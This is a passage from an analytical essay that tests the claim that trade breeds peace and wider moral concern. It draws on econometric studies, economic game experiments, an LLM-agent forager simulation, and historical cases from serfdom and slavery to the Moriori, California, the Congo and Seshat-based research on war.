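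L is the loss that war would cause, as a share of the two countries' welfare. V here measures how uncertain each side is about the other's prospects, not the value of seized assets. b is a country's imports from its rival as a share of its income, and m is its imports from the rest of the world. The constant k is the loss war would cause if there were no foreign trade, τ is how much war raises the cost of trading with the enemy, and the constant a measures how much other suppliers reduce the loss. A country that imports a lot from the rest of the world relies less on its own and its rival's factories, which the war would damage.

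Suppose k is 0.25, τ is 0.5, a is 0.05 and V is 0.3. If imports from the rival (b) are 5% and imports from the rest of the world (m) are 20%, then L is 0.265 and the chance of war is 22%. Doubling b to 10% lowers the chance to 7%. If b stays at 5% but m triples to 60%, the chance rises to 33%.

When trade barriers fall everywhere, b and m both rise. In the model, if all countries are identical, war between any two of them becomes more likely when a(R − 2) is greater than τ, where R is the number of countries. With the numbers above, this happens when there are more than 12 countries. If the world has only two blocs, freer trade makes war between them less likely. Martin and colleagues therefore suggest that globalization produces more local wars and fewer world wars, though they say they can't test the claim about world wars.

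They tested the rest on data for 1950 to 2000. They counted displays and uses of force as conflicts, but not threats. About a fifth of the conflicts were wars with at least 1,000 military deaths. Trade between the two opponents fell by more than 35% and took about 17 years to recover. Oneal and Russett reported a drop of only 8%, so reverse causation may be a bigger problem than they thought.

To test whether trade itself affects the risk of conflict, Martin and colleagues used trade figures from four years earlier, compared each pair of countries with itself over time, and looked at changes in trade that came from European tariff cuts for poor countries and from economic growth elsewhere. With every approach, they found that trade with the rest of the world made conflict between two countries more likely. The evidence that trade between the two countries made conflict less likely was weaker.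 That effect disappeared in some of the comparisons over time, perhaps because countries in conflict keep poor trade records.

The effects were large for countries less than 1,000 kilometers apart. In 2000 such a pair had a 4.46% chance of a military conflict. Martin and colleagues estimate that the chance would have been 4.81% if only the pair's trade with each other had stayed at its 1970 level, 3.41% if only their trade with other countries had, and 3.67% if both had. Thirty years of globalization therefore raised the risk by about a fifth. For countries more than 2,000 kilometers apart, the effect was tiny.

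Marginal Revolution's *Free Trade and Peace* (2019) quotes a study by Lee and Pyun, who disagree with Martin and colleagues about trade with the rest of the world. Using 243,225 observations from the same fifty years, Lee and Pyun found that both this trade and trade between two rivals promote peace. The two teams agree that trade between rivals reduces the risk of war, particularly if they are neighbors. Lee and Pyun also find that global openness promotes peace less between neighbors than between distant countries, and Martin and colleagues think it makes war between neighbors more likely. The benefit of trading with a particular country is therefore better established than the benefit of openness in general.

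### Trade that leaders expect to lose

The political scientist Dale Copeland (2022) argues in *When Trade Leads to War* that these studies measure the wrong thing, because leaders care more about the trade they expect in future than the trade they have now. A state that expects its trade to continue will behave cautiously to protect it, but one that depends on imports and expects to be cut off may attack while it still can. In 1941, for example, Japan depended on oil that the United States and Britain controlled, and an American embargo helped convince its leaders to go to war.

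The choice between trading and seizing depends on how long leaders expect trade to last. With the same figures as before, trade that brings in 10 a period is worth 100 if it continues indefinitely. If leaders expect an embargo after two periods, it is worth only 10 + 9, or 19, even though goods are still arriving. A state that could gain 70 by seizing what it needs would therefore keep the peace if its leaders expected trade to continue indefinitely, but attack if they expected the embargo.

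This could explain why heavy trade sometimes comes before peace and sometimes before war. The review essay *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* finds considerable evidence for both the liberal view that dependence makes war costly and the realist view that it makes states feel vulnerable. But expectations are hard to measure, and leaders who want a war for other reasons may cite threats to trade to justify it. A reviewer for H-Diplo/ISSF accepts that leaders worry about future markets but has concerns about both Copeland's argument and his research design. Expectations also depend on what a state has already done, as when Japan faced an embargo largely because it had invaded its neighbors.

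Copeland warned in August 2022 that China might invade Taiwan if it expected to lose access to the advanced chips made there. Two months later the United States restricted China's access to some of the most advanced chips, including ones made in Taiwan, and China did not invade in response. Copeland could answer that China kept access to most other chips and that an attack might have destroyed the factories. Both points are reasonable, but they show how hard it is to predict which loss of trade would lead to war.

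### 1914 and 2022

European countries went to war in 1914 even though their economies were more integrated than ever before. One war can't refute the theory that trade makes war less likely, since a 43% reduction in risk still leaves more than half the risk. But a few huge wars account for most war deaths, so if trade prevented border incidents but not world wars, it would save relatively few lives.

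Britain and Germany were major customers of each other, but the prospect of losing that trade did not deter them from war in 1914. The quarrel began between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, however, and their history fits Martin and colleagues' model rather well. In 1906 Austria-Hungary closed its border to Serbian livestock. Serbia found other buyers, so by 1914 it had much less to lose from a war with its neighbor. Copeland's theory fits less well. German leaders did fear that their position would get worse, but they worried at least as much about Russia's growing army as about markets.

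Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the European Union got about 40% of its natural gas from Russia, and oil and gas exports provided more than half of the Russian government's revenue. Both sides had a lot to lose, but Copeland argues that Europe was more dependent, because a cut in supply would raise the price of gas and so cost Russia little revenue. Europeans had also kept buying after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, so Vladimir Putin could expect them to do so again. CEPR's *Trade war and reconstruction* likewise argues that Europe's dependence probably made the decision to attack easier, by making sanctions more expensive for Europe. Russia bargained harder because Europe had more to lose, and Putin seems to have overestimated how much Europe would put up with.

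Copeland adds that Russia expected its leverage to shrink. In 2010 prospectors found gas in eastern Ukraine equal to about five years of the EU's consumption, and Ukraine invited Western companies to develop it. Ukraine might then have stopped buying Russian gas and begun to compete with it. Copeland considers this motive secondary to Putin's fears about security and his wish to rebuild an empire, so the invasion is only a weak test of the theory. It is clearer evidence against the idea that a large volume of trade is enough to prevent war. Trade between Russia and Ukraine, however, had collapsed after 2014, which fits both the theory that trade prevents war and the theory that conflict prevents trade.

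### A partner with a substitute

Trade protects a country only to the extent that its partner gains more from trading with it than from the next best alternative. In the trade-or-seize comparison, if lasting trade is worth 100 and seizure is worth 70, a party with no alternative will trade. But if it could gain 8 a period, or 80 in total, by buying from someone else or doing the work itself, attacking would bring it 150, so it attacks. This can happen even if trade between the two has not declined.

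Martin and colleagues' data offer little evidence that other countries punish an attacker by refusing to trade with it. After a conflict, the countries involved exported about as much as before to the rest of the world and imported at most around 5% less from it. But most of those conflicts were small, and the sanctions on Russia show that outsiders sometimes react strongly. The data also cover only sovereign states, so they leave out the peoples whom trading empires had already colonized.

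Martin and colleagues' result depends on other countries' goods being able to replace the partner's. They say it might reverse for complements, which make the partner's goods more valuable. For example, a carmaker that buys engines from one country and steel from another needs more steel when it buys more engines. A country that supplies a complement could therefore become safer as its partner trades more widely.

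But being indispensable can make a country a target, as Copeland fears for Taiwan, which supplies more than 90% of China's high-tech chips. Taiwan is safer if its chip factories would not survive an invasion, or would not work without the people who run them. As Angell argued about credit, some wealth is useful only if its owners cooperate. Trade does little to protect a weaker party if its partner can replace its work and could use its land and machines without its help.

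## Whether trading with strangers makes people care about them

Even where trade keeps two countries at peace, each may value the other only as a customer. But the fourth step of the directional argument requires that dealing with strangers make people care about them for their own sake. Everyday behavior is poor evidence for that, because a shopkeeper who never cheats customers may just want them to come back. Researchers have therefore looked for situations in which people can't gain anything by being kind.

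### Sharing money with someone you can't identify

In the Dictator Game, a researcher gives one player some money, and that player decides how much to share with a second. Neither finds out who the other is, and they play only once, so the first player can't earn a reputation or a favor in return. A purely selfish player would keep everything. In the Ultimatum Game, the second player can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing, so even a selfish player might make a generous offer for fear of rejection. The Dictator Game is therefore the better test of intrinsic concern.

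The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the Ultimatum Game in 15 small-scale societies and published their first results in 2001. Average offers ranged from 26% of the money among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Offers tended to be higher in societies more involved in markets, but the researchers had to rank that involvement largely by their own judgment.

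For a second round of games, reported in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, Henrich and colleagues (2010) had 2,148 people in 15 populations, ten of them new, divide one day's local wage. They also measured the share of its calories that each household bought instead of growing, hunting or fishing. The Hadza foragers of Tanzania bought none of their food, while the participants in Missouri and in Accra, the capital of Ghana, bought all of it. After adjusting for religion, income, education and several other differences, the researchers estimated that offers in the Dictator Game were about 17 percentage points higher in a community that bought all its food than in one that bought none.

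That is a large difference, since average offers ranged only from 26% to 47%. But even the least generous population gave about a quarter of a day's wage to someone they couldn't identify, so people don't need markets to share anything with strangers.

Fear of punishment doesn't seem to explain the pattern. Nobody can punish a low offer in the Dictator Game. In the games that allowed punishment, the link with markets stayed the same after Henrich and colleagues accounted for how readily each population punished low offers.

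The Au of New Guinea are an exception, since they bought only 1% of their food but made fairly high offers. Henrich and colleagues added a second New Guinea population to see whether this was a fluke, and it behaved in much the same way. In the Dictator Game, average market involvement accounted for about half of the variation between populations, but all the measured factors together accounted for only about a tenth of the variation between individuals.

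It is also unclear whether the players cared about each other. Henrich and colleagues think cash and anonymity prompt people to follow their local rules for dealing with outsiders, and someone can follow a rule about splitting money fairly without caring what happens to the other person afterwards. The players also usually came from the same community, so the games don't show how people would treat foreigners.

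### Folktales and trade routes

Peoples who were already fair to strangers may have found it easier to trade. To find out whether trade came first, the economist Benjamin Enke (2023), in *Market exposure and human morality*, used a catalogue of the stories and images in the folklore of 943 pre-industrial societies. He measured how often the folklore involved ideas such as trade and money, and how often it involved universal values, such as justice and tolerance, compared with values tied to a group, such as family and obedience.

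Societies whose stories featured more trade also expressed more universal values in those stories. The link held even when comparing neighboring societies less than 100 kilometers apart, which probably had a lot else in common, but it was fairly weak, with a correlation of 0.22 after basic adjustments. Stories about education were associated with less universal values. This doesn't fit well with Aaronson's view that education widened people's empathy, although folktales about teachers are a crude measure of what people knew.

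Enke then looked at two things that encourage trade but are unlikely to result from a people's morals. One was living near an old trade route. The other was living among varied landscapes, where neighbors produce different goods and so have more to exchange. Using only the differences in trade that these two predicted, he again found that trade went with universal values, and the estimated effect was more than three times as large as before.

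This is the best evidence that trade came first, but trade routes also spread religion. Enke took his data on the routes from a study of how trade helped to spread Islam, and he notes that scholars often attribute universal values to religions with a moralizing god. If merchants brought a new religion along with their goods, the religion, rather than the trade, could have changed people's values. This objection applies less to varied landscapes, and Enke got similar results when he used them alone. He also acknowledges that counting words ignores their context, so a tale about a merchant who mocks justice would count in favor of the theory.

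In an article for the IMF (2025), Enke writes that societies with looser ties among relatives also tend to have more universal values. In a review of this research, he describes an emerging consensus that such differences are partly functional, meaning that people's morals suit whoever they need to cooperate with. This would help explain why people care about strangers who are useful to them, but like Wright's theory, it gives no reason to expect that concern to last once the strangers stop being useful.

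### Honest hunters and honest clerks

Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco (2023), in *Market Participation and Moral Decision-Making*, tested 543 people in 13 towns and settlements in Greenland instead of comparing whole societies. Some residents there live largely by hunting and fishing, while their neighbors work in shops and offices. An earlier version of the study, in Agneman's *Essays on the Political Economy of Development* (2020), gives the details.

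Each participant rolled a die in private and reported the result, earning 10 Danish kroner for a one and up to 60 for a six. Honest reports would average 35 kroner. The researchers randomly told some participants that any money they didn't claim would go to someone from their own town or settlement. They told others that it would go to another participant, without saying where that person lived, and told the rest nothing about it. Reports averaged 35.1 kroner when the money would go to someone from the same town or settlement, and about 39 in the other two groups.

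People who got at least half their food from hunting, fishing, gathering or sharing accounted for all the cheating. They reported about 41 kroner on average when no neighbor stood to lose, and about 34 when one did. People who bought most of their food were honest in both cases. Sorting participants by occupation gave the same pattern, with a larger gap.

These comparisons are more convincing than those between distant societies, because the hunters and the clerks lived in the same places. But their jobs were not randomly assigned, and Agneman's estimates were too imprecise to rule out self-selection. The game also measures honesty rather than kindness. Self-reported altruism was unrelated to what people reported in the game, so Agneman thinks the hunters had a rule against cheating neighbors, not a special fondness for them. This result seems to fit Lecky's view that industry makes people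 truthful but does little else for their morals.

Enke cites an experiment in Italy, published by the sociologist Delia Baldassarri in 2020, that measured help instead. The experiment involved leaving letters for passersby to find, and people in areas with more developed markets were more likely to send them on. Posting a stranger's letter helps the stranger but takes very little effort.

### The mouse and the leprosy patient

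Trade also affects many who take no part in it. Armin Falk and Nora Szech's *Morals and Markets* (2013) reports a famous experiment in which these bystanders were mice left over from animal research. Participants could take €10 and let a mouse die, or refuse the money and have the researchers keep it alive. About 46% took the money. In another version, a buyer and a seller bargained over €20, and a mouse died if they reached a deal. Over ten rounds, 72% of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less at least once. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

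Luetge and Rusch (2013), in *The Systematic Place of Morals in Markets*, objected that this was much too general, because a market can also improve behavior, for instance when a shop that turns away customers of a certain race loses money. Falk and Szech replied that they had studied harm to third parties, not the effect of markets on the traders. Their result is therefore compatible with Henrich's, since the same person could learn in a market both to treat customers fairly and to ignore harm to a third party such as the mouse.

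Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, noticed that Falk and Szech had compared a single decision outside a market with ten rounds inside one. They repeated the experiment with a donation that would pay for surgery on a leprosy patient in India, and found almost the same gap. Of the people who decided once, alone, 41% were willing to cancel the donation for 10 Swiss francs or less, compared with 75% in the ten-round market. They also tested a one-round market, where 42% were willing, and ten decisions made alone, where 69% were. Repetition clearly made people more willing to cancel the donation, but the researchers could not distinguish any effect of the market from chance.

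Part of the reason is that both teams classed people by the lowest price they would accept in any round, so someone with a 12% chance of taking the money in each round would have a 72% chance of taking it at least once in ten rounds. But when Bartling and colleagues used each person's typical price instead, they still found that more people took the money when the choice was repeated. They suggest that people who behave well in one round may feel entitled to behave badly in another.

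Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, matched the number of rounds and still found some erosion of morals in markets where each person could trade only one unit. The erosion was much worse where any single trader could supply the whole market, so refusing to trade seemed to save nobody. Each trade canceled part of a donation for measles vaccines. In that market, 83% of participants tried to make trades that earned them almost nothing at a large cost to the charity, compared with 16% in the one-unit market.

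When Ziegler and colleagues asked traders how inappropriate the trading was, their answers barely differed between the mildest of these markets and the most destructive. So a bystander can lose protection without anyone coming to think that the bystander matters less.

Other experiments give mixed results. When Riehm, Fugger and colleagues (2020) offered a broad sample of Germans trades that would harm others, most refused. Chen and Reinhart, in *Markets and Morality*, randomly assigned workers in several countries to different kinds of pay. In poor countries, competing for prizes strengthened workers' belief that some acts are wrong whatever the consequences, especially acts towards outsiders. It also made productive workers give more to charity and unproductive ones give less.

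A single experiment can't settle whether competition affects morals. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, had 45 teams each design their own test of this question, and ran the tests on a total of 18,123 people. On average, competition made behavior slightly worse. If you randomly picked one person who had competed and one who hadn't, the one who hadn't would behave better only about 52% of the time. Results also varied widely with the design, so a team that ran only one test could easily have reported the opposite.

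### A simulated band of foragers

An hour-long laboratory experiment can't reproduce the effects that generations of dealing with strangers might have. In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried to simulate generations of prehistoric foragers using AI agents that ran on language models. The agents could gather plants, hunt together, share food, talk, rob, fight and have children. Each run began with eight agents, two of each of four moral types. Selfish agents cared only about themselves, kin-focused agents cared about their families, reciprocal agents cared about those who cared about others in the same way, and universal agents cared about everyone.

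The table shows how many runs ended with at least one living agent of each type. Several types could survive the same run.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, visible types | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the universal and reciprocal types were the most stable. The results support this for the universal agents, who survived in at least half the runs in every setting. They did best when nobody could see anyone else's type, because agents who help everyone don't waste time working out whom to trust and never wrongly reject a friend. The case for the reciprocal agents is weaker, since in the first setting they survived no more often than the selfish ones. Kin-focused agents did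 best there, partly by accepting help from universal agents and using what they saved to help their own children. The other settings had only four runs each, so a lead of three to two there is a difference of one run.

The simulation can't test whether dealing with strangers widens concern, because no agent's concern could change. The researchers assigned each agent its type, and children inherited their parents' type exactly. The results show which types survive, so they are closer to Darwin's point about sympathetic communities than to Wright's point about trade.

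The foragers had no markets either. Some were stronger than others, but nearly everyone could eventually help with a hunt or return a gift of food, so caring about everyone tended to be beneficial. To learn how the universal type fares when caring brings no benefit, researchers would have to add a group that could never contribute anything.

### Contracts and distant consequences

The historian Thomas Haskell proposed a different link between trade and concern in a two-part 1985 article, *Capitalism and the Origins of the Humanitarian Sensibility*. Most people know that strangers are starving somewhere. They could sell a car, fly there and save at least one, yet they don't feel like murderers for staying at home. Haskell thought this was because such a rescue is so far outside ordinary routines that nobody expects it. If people could save the stranger by a familiar, easy method, he argued,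 they would start to feel responsible for not using it.

Haskell argued that markets made such methods familiar. A London merchant who promised to deliver Jamaican sugar in eight months had to keep promises to people far away and think about the distant results of each decision. People with these habits could see that buying sugar helped keep someone enslaved and that they could organize to stop it. In the early 1790s, hundreds of thousands of people in Britain gave up sugar grown by slaves.

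This theory supports the inclusion claim better than the others do, because the people who benefit don't have to be trading partners. The sugar boycotters, for example, had nothing to gain from the enslaved. But the habits Haskell describes don't by themselves make people care about strangers, and he presented the market only as a precondition for humanitarianism. People had to already believe that they should help strangers when they could.

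Slave traders are an obvious problem for Haskell's account, because they insured voyages, kept promises across an ocean and planned for consequences a year away, yet most of them felt no duty to stop. The Dutch were among the most commercial people in Europe but never produced a large antislavery movement. The historian David Brion Davis explained British abolitionism partly by class, arguing that condemning slavery made the hardships of wage labor look acceptable by comparison. Haskell's account is better at explaining how people who already cared about slavery could come to feel responsible for it than at explaining why they cared or why the movement began when it did.

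### Exports and bondage

In two large cases, growing trade went with harsher treatment of the people who produced the goods. From about 1500, landlords in Poland and eastern Germany sold more and more grain to Western Europe, much of it shipped through Danzig to Amsterdam. Over the same period they tightened serfdom. A Polish law of 1520 required peasants to work at least one day a week on the lord's land without pay, and by the seventeenth century many owed three days or more. Other laws stopped them from leaving.

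Trade can't be the whole explanation. Eastern Europeans ate most of their grain, and Russian lords tightened serfdom while exporting very little. Scarce labor also gave eastern landlords a reason to tie workers to the land, but labor was scarce in Western Europe after the Black Death too, and serfdom declined there. Many historians attribute the difference to the greater power of eastern lords, who faced weaker towns and kings.

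The United States had about 0.7 million enslaved people in 1790 and about 4 million in 1860, when cotton made up more than half of the country's exports. The increase alone proves little, because nearly all of it came from births after Congress banned the import of slaves in 1808, and the free population grew even faster. The effect of cotton is clearer in what owners did. Demand for cotton raised the price of a slave, so freeing one became more expensive. Owners and dealers moved roughly a million people from the older slave states to the cotton lands further south and west, often separating them from their families.

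Slaveholders' opinions moved in the same direction. Many of the founding generation had called slavery an evil they couldn't easily end, but in 1837 Senator John C. Calhoun called it a "positive good". This fits Wright's view that people's interests shape their opinions of others, but here those interests worked against the people whose labor was most valuable.

### Who can refuse

A trading partner can refuse a bad offer, but a serf or slave can't. Suppose a worker picks cotton worth 20, and other planters would pay 12 for the work. If the worker is free, the planter has to pay at least 12 and keeps at most 8. If the planter instead holds the worker by force and spends 5 on food and 4 on guards, the planter keeps 11, at least 3 more than with a free worker.

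Now suppose foreign demand doubles the price of cotton. The worker's cotton is worth 40, and rival planters would pay the worker 24. A planter who hires free workers keeps 16 from each, while one who uses force still spends 9 and keeps 31. Coercion now earns the planter 15 more than hiring, so trade has given the planter more reason to hold the worker by force and to pay for guards and friendly politicians. If workers could escape so easily that guarding each one cost 20, the planter would keep only 15 by using force and would do better to hire.

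Trade can thus make people's work more valuable without improving their lives, because someone else may be able to take the gain. Contact and dependence also did little for enslaved people. Planters saw them every day and relied on them for a living. A merchant in Liverpool might never meet the planter whose cotton he bought, but the two had reason to deal fairly with each other because each could take his business elsewhere. For decades they dealt fairly with each other in cotton that enslaved people had picked.

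## How technologically stronger societies treated weaker ones

Slaves and serfs couldn't refuse a bad bargain because someone had already taken that power from them. Conquest is a common way of taking it, so it is a good test of the directional argument. If mutual gain or moral reasoning protects the weak, some strong societies should have held back even when they stood to gain more by seizing what they wanted than by trading for it.

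### The Great Lakes while neither side could win

The Great Lakes region is a useful case because the balance of power there shifted several times. *The Middle Ground* (White 1991) describes a common world that Native people and Europeans built there between 1650 and 1815. It depended on the two sides being roughly equal in power, so that neither could force the other to obey, and on each wanting what the other had. The French wanted beaver furs and allies against Britain, and their Native partners wanted guns, cloth and metal tools.

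From the 1640s to the 1660s, Iroquois attacks drove many Algonquian-speaking peoples from their homes and into contact with French traders and missionaries, according to Cameron Blevins's summary of Richard White's *The Middle Ground*. The refugees came to call the French governor Onontio and to treat him as a father, who was supposed to give presents and settle quarrels. White argues that each side justified its requests by appealing to what it took to be the other's values. Both sides often misunderstood those values, but the misunderstandings still produced customs that both could accept.

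The French and Algonquians compromised over how to handle murder. French law called for the killer's execution, while Algonquian custom allowed the killer's side to "cover" the dead with gifts to the victim's relatives. In practice, the French sometimes gave the gifts, and Native villages sometimes let the French punish a killer. These compromises did not require affection. White writes that "people did not come together to love one another", and that their world could be violent and horrifying. He also finds that the French had the most influence when they gave goods freely and lost it when they used force.

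The arrangement flourished in the first half of the eighteenth century and weakened in the 1740s and 1750s as British traders competed with the French. After Britain defeated the French in Canada in 1760, General Jeffery Amherst no longer had to compete with them for Native friendship, so he cut back the gifts and tried to rule by command. In 1763 Native forces, including those of the Ottawa leader Pontiac, captured most of the British posts in the region. The British went back to gifts and mediation, and tried to stop colonists from settling west of the Appalachians. Moral opinions can't have changed much in three years, but the British had learned that ignoring Native people led to war.

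The need for partners then disappeared, because American settlers wanted land to farm and Native people were only an obstacle to that. Blevins dates the collapse of the middle ground to the Revolutionary War of 1775 to 1783, when backcountry settlers no longer saw any reason to accommodate their Native neighbors. Native nations killed more than 600 American soldiers in one battle in 1791, but they lost a decisive battle in 1794 and gave up most of Ohio the following year. Ohio's settler population grew from about 45,000 in 1800 to about 580,000 in 1820. Native people lost their last powerful ally in the region when Britain made peace with the United States at the end of 1814. In 1830, Congress passed a law to move eastern nations beyond the Mississippi.

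The historian Gilles Havard disputes part of White's account, arguing that the French were the masters and used mediation to control their allies. White accepts that mediation could be a form of power but replies that its methods were largely Native and that French officials found it slow and costly. James Merrell found no middle ground in nearby Pennsylvania, where mediators failed to overcome distrust, and Henry Reynolds found none in Australia. White never claimed a middle ground would appear everywhere, and the Australian case fits the theory rather well, since settlers there wanted land and mostly faced small groups without guns.

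The Great Lakes region is a poorer test of whether concern for a group can outlast the group's usefulness, because most of the people who took the land were newcomers who had never depended on Native people. French traders had often married into Native families, and some might have kept treating their relatives decently after the furs ran out. The concern that grew out of a century of dealings may have been real, but the people who felt it no longer held power.

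### The Moriori

In late 1835 a British ship carried about 900 people from two Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, to the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand. They arrived weak from the voyage, and the Moriori who lived there nursed them back to health, according to Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia. When the newcomers, who had guns, began to claim the land, about 1,000 Moriori men met to decide what to do. The younger men pointed out that they outnumbered the invaders two to one. The elders answered that a sacred law, 24 generations old, forbade them to fight, and the council obeyed it.

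The invaders killed between 200 and 300 Moriori and enslaved the rest. The Moriori, who had helped the invaders when they most needed it, followed a strict moral rule against killing and killed nobody, so the rule protected only the invaders.

By 1862 only 101 Moriori remained. That year their elders sent the government a list of 226 people who had been murdered and 1,366 who had died of "despair", the NZ Herald reports. Killings account for about 14% of the deaths on the list. Te Ara's *Chatham Islands* notes that influenza and measles killed Māori on the islands too. But the invaders housed the Moriori badly, worked them to exhaustion and forbade them to marry or have children, so the effects of disease are hard to separate from the effects of this treatment. If an epidemic would kill 20 in every 100 free and well-fed people but kills 50 in every 100 slaves, then slavery accounts for 30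 of those 50 deaths, even though all 50 people died of disease.

Ngāti Mutunga's descendants on the islands object to how historians tell this story. McClurg (2017), in *Special Factors (3) Relevant to Ngāti Mutunga o Wharekauri Settlement Redress*, argues on their behalf that the best-known history, by Michael King, is one-sided. Moriori commissioned it, and it relies heavily on one man, Hirawanu Tapu, who was trying to win land for them in court. These are fair reasons to be cautious about details. But bias in Moriori sources can't explain the number killed, because the figure of about 300 in New Zealand's *Moriori Claims Settlement Act 2021* comes from Māori accounts and is higher than the Moriori elders' own count.

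Brett (2015), in *'The miserable remnant of this ill-used people'*, calls the Moriori case a genocide and says colonialism contributed indirectly, since contact with Britain and Australia supplied both the means and some of the racial ideas. Even so, the case is hard to reconcile with the view that conquest comes from something peculiar to Europeans.

### California

The Native population of California fell from perhaps 150,000 to 30,000 between 1846 and 1873, according to UCLA's page on the historian Benjamin Madley's book *An American Genocide*. Newsweek's *California Slaughter* (2016) reports Madley's estimate that vigilantes, state militiamen and federal soldiers killed between 9,000 and 16,000 people, and probably many more. Those killings equal roughly 8% to 13% of the fall in population. The encyclopedia article *California genocide* attributes the rest to disease, hunger and low birth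 rates, and estimates that up to several thousand people starved or died of overwork.

Here too, policy made the other causes worse. Settlers kidnapped women and children and drove people away from the places where they gathered food. An 1850 state law let settlers force Native people to work for them. Erin Blakemore, writing for the History Channel, cites Madley's figure of about $1.7 million for state spending on the killing.

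When California belonged to Mexico, ranchers relied on Native people for most of their labor, which gave Native workers some protection, though never much. The gold rush of 1849 brought many people who could do the same work, and the non-Native population rose from around 14,000 in 1848 to more than 350,000 in 1860. Native workers lost much of their protection because settlers could now replace them. Darwin expected something close to this to happen to weaker peoples everywhere.

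Historians disagree about what to call the treatment of Native people in California. Robert Hine and John Faragher consider it the clearest case of genocide on the American frontier, as Newsweek notes, while Gary Clayton Anderson prefers "ethnic cleansing" because American policy aimed to remove Native people rather than destroy them. Madley says in an interview on the History News Network that the death toll rests on conservative estimates, and that Californians openly and repeatedly declared that they intended to get rid of the Indians. The dispute is mainly about what the government intended, which makes little difference to the test because a people can lose nearly everything even when a neighbor only wants to remove them.

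### The Congo Free State

In the Congo, the stronger side badly needed the weaker side's labor. King Leopold II of Belgium ruled the Congo Free State as his own property from 1885 to 1908. In the 1890s demand for tires made wild rubber valuable, and Leopold's agents and their soldiers forced villagers to collect it. They held women hostage until the men met their quotas, burned villages that resisted, and sometimes cut off people's hands. Rubber exports rose from roughly 100 tons in 1890 to about 6,000 in 1901.

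E. D. Morel, a clerk at a Liverpool shipping firm, noticed that ships from the Congo reached Antwerp full of rubber and ivory and went back carrying mostly guns, ammunition and officers. He concluded that a country sending out so much and getting so little in return couldn't be trading. By value, the Congo was more closely tied to the world economy than ever, but the people doing the work had no say in the price.

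Nobody knows how many died, because nobody took a proper census until the 1920s. Estimates of the fall in population run from about 1 million to 15 million. The journalist Adam Hochschild, in *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998), suggests about 10 million, or half the population, and says that disease killed far more people than bullets. Sleeping sickness was spreading anyway, but among people whom soldiers had driven into the forest and who had no time to grow food because they were collecting rubber. Hochschild's figure also includes children who were never born because their parents were apart, starving or in hiding, so it measures lost population rather than murders.

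### Where conquest was expensive

Ethiopia faced the same European powers as the Congo but stayed independent. In March 1896 Emperor Menelik II led an army of about 100,000, most of them with firearms, against fewer than 18,000 soldiers under Italian command at Adwa. His army killed around 6,000 of them, and Italy recognized Ethiopia's independence that October. Trade had helped mostly by letting Menelik buy rifles. These arms protected Ethiopia until 1935. Italy could still trade with Ethiopia then, but aircraft and poison gas had made conquest easier, and Italian forces took the country in seven months.

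The Comanche rode horses descended from those the Spanish brought to America. In the eighteenth century they controlled the southern Great Plains and raided deep into Texas and Mexico. The Spanish governor of New Mexico made peace with them in 1786, offering trade and regular gifts. In the nineteenth century the Comanche lost people to disease and the buffalo to hunters, and the United States army forced the last free bands onto a reservation in 1875.

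Power protected both peoples, but they still treated others harshly. The Comanche took captives and enslaved many of them, and Menelik used some of the same rifles to conquer the peoples south of the Ethiopian highlands.

### Whether war built the large societies

If stronger societies usually took what they could, conquest may also explain how cooperation grew to such a large scale. In *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) tested this idea against rival theories, using data on 373 societies in 35 regions from 9600 BCE to 1900 CE from Seshat, a historical database. They measured each society's size, the number of levels in its hierarchies, and how specialized its government was. They then tested 17 possible causes, including farming, irrigation, trade, money, class divisions, religion and war, in more than 100,000 combinations.

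Big societies tend to have both markets and armies, so a simple correlation can't show which came first. Turchin and colleagues asked which factors in one century predicted a society's size and complexity in the next, given how large and complex it already was. The spread of iron weapons and cavalry was the strongest predictor. The range of a society's other military technology also helped predict size and complexity, as did productive and long-established farming. Markets and money were not in the best models.

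Their equation for a society's size can be written as

S′ = −0.24 + 1.2S − 0.04S² + 0.10A + 0.00002L + 0.16W,

leaving out random error. S is size in one century and S′ is size in the next, on a scale where each extra point means roughly ten times as large. A is the farm yield in tons per hectare, and L is the number of years since people in the region took up farming. W is 0 before iron and cavalry arrive and 2 once both have. Take a society at 5 on the scale with yields of 1.5 tons and 4,500 years of farming. Without iron or cavalry, it stays at 5. If both arrive, it reaches 5.32 after a century, which makes it about twice as large, and about 5.9 after four centuries, which makes it about eight times as large.

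Big Think reports several objections. William Taylor notes that archaeologists are unsure when people began to ride horses. Monique Borgerhoff Mulder questions whether cavalry could have caused empires that appeared 300 or 400 years later, though the equation predicts a slow response. The Inca built a large empire with neither iron nor horses. More studies of the same kind may not settle the matter, because most of them rely on Seshat. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* counts eight quantitative studies of social complexity, six of which use it.

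The measures also somewhat favor war as the explanation for larger societies. Seshat records many kinds of weapons and armor, but the test recorded markets only as present or absent, which is a poor measure of how much people traded. Weapons show that people faced danger, but not that one group conquered another. Villages might have united voluntarily against raiders on horseback, in which case the larger society would have formed for mutual gain.

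Even so, the study makes the second step of the directional argument look less benign. Many people joined larger networks because an army conquered them, though some of their descendants benefited. Rome conquered Gaul in the 50s BCE, killing and enslaving people on a huge scale, and in 212 CE it made nearly every free person in the empire a citizen. Inclusion can therefore follow conquest, but here it took more than 250 years, so the people who gained from it weren't the ones who had suffered the conquest.

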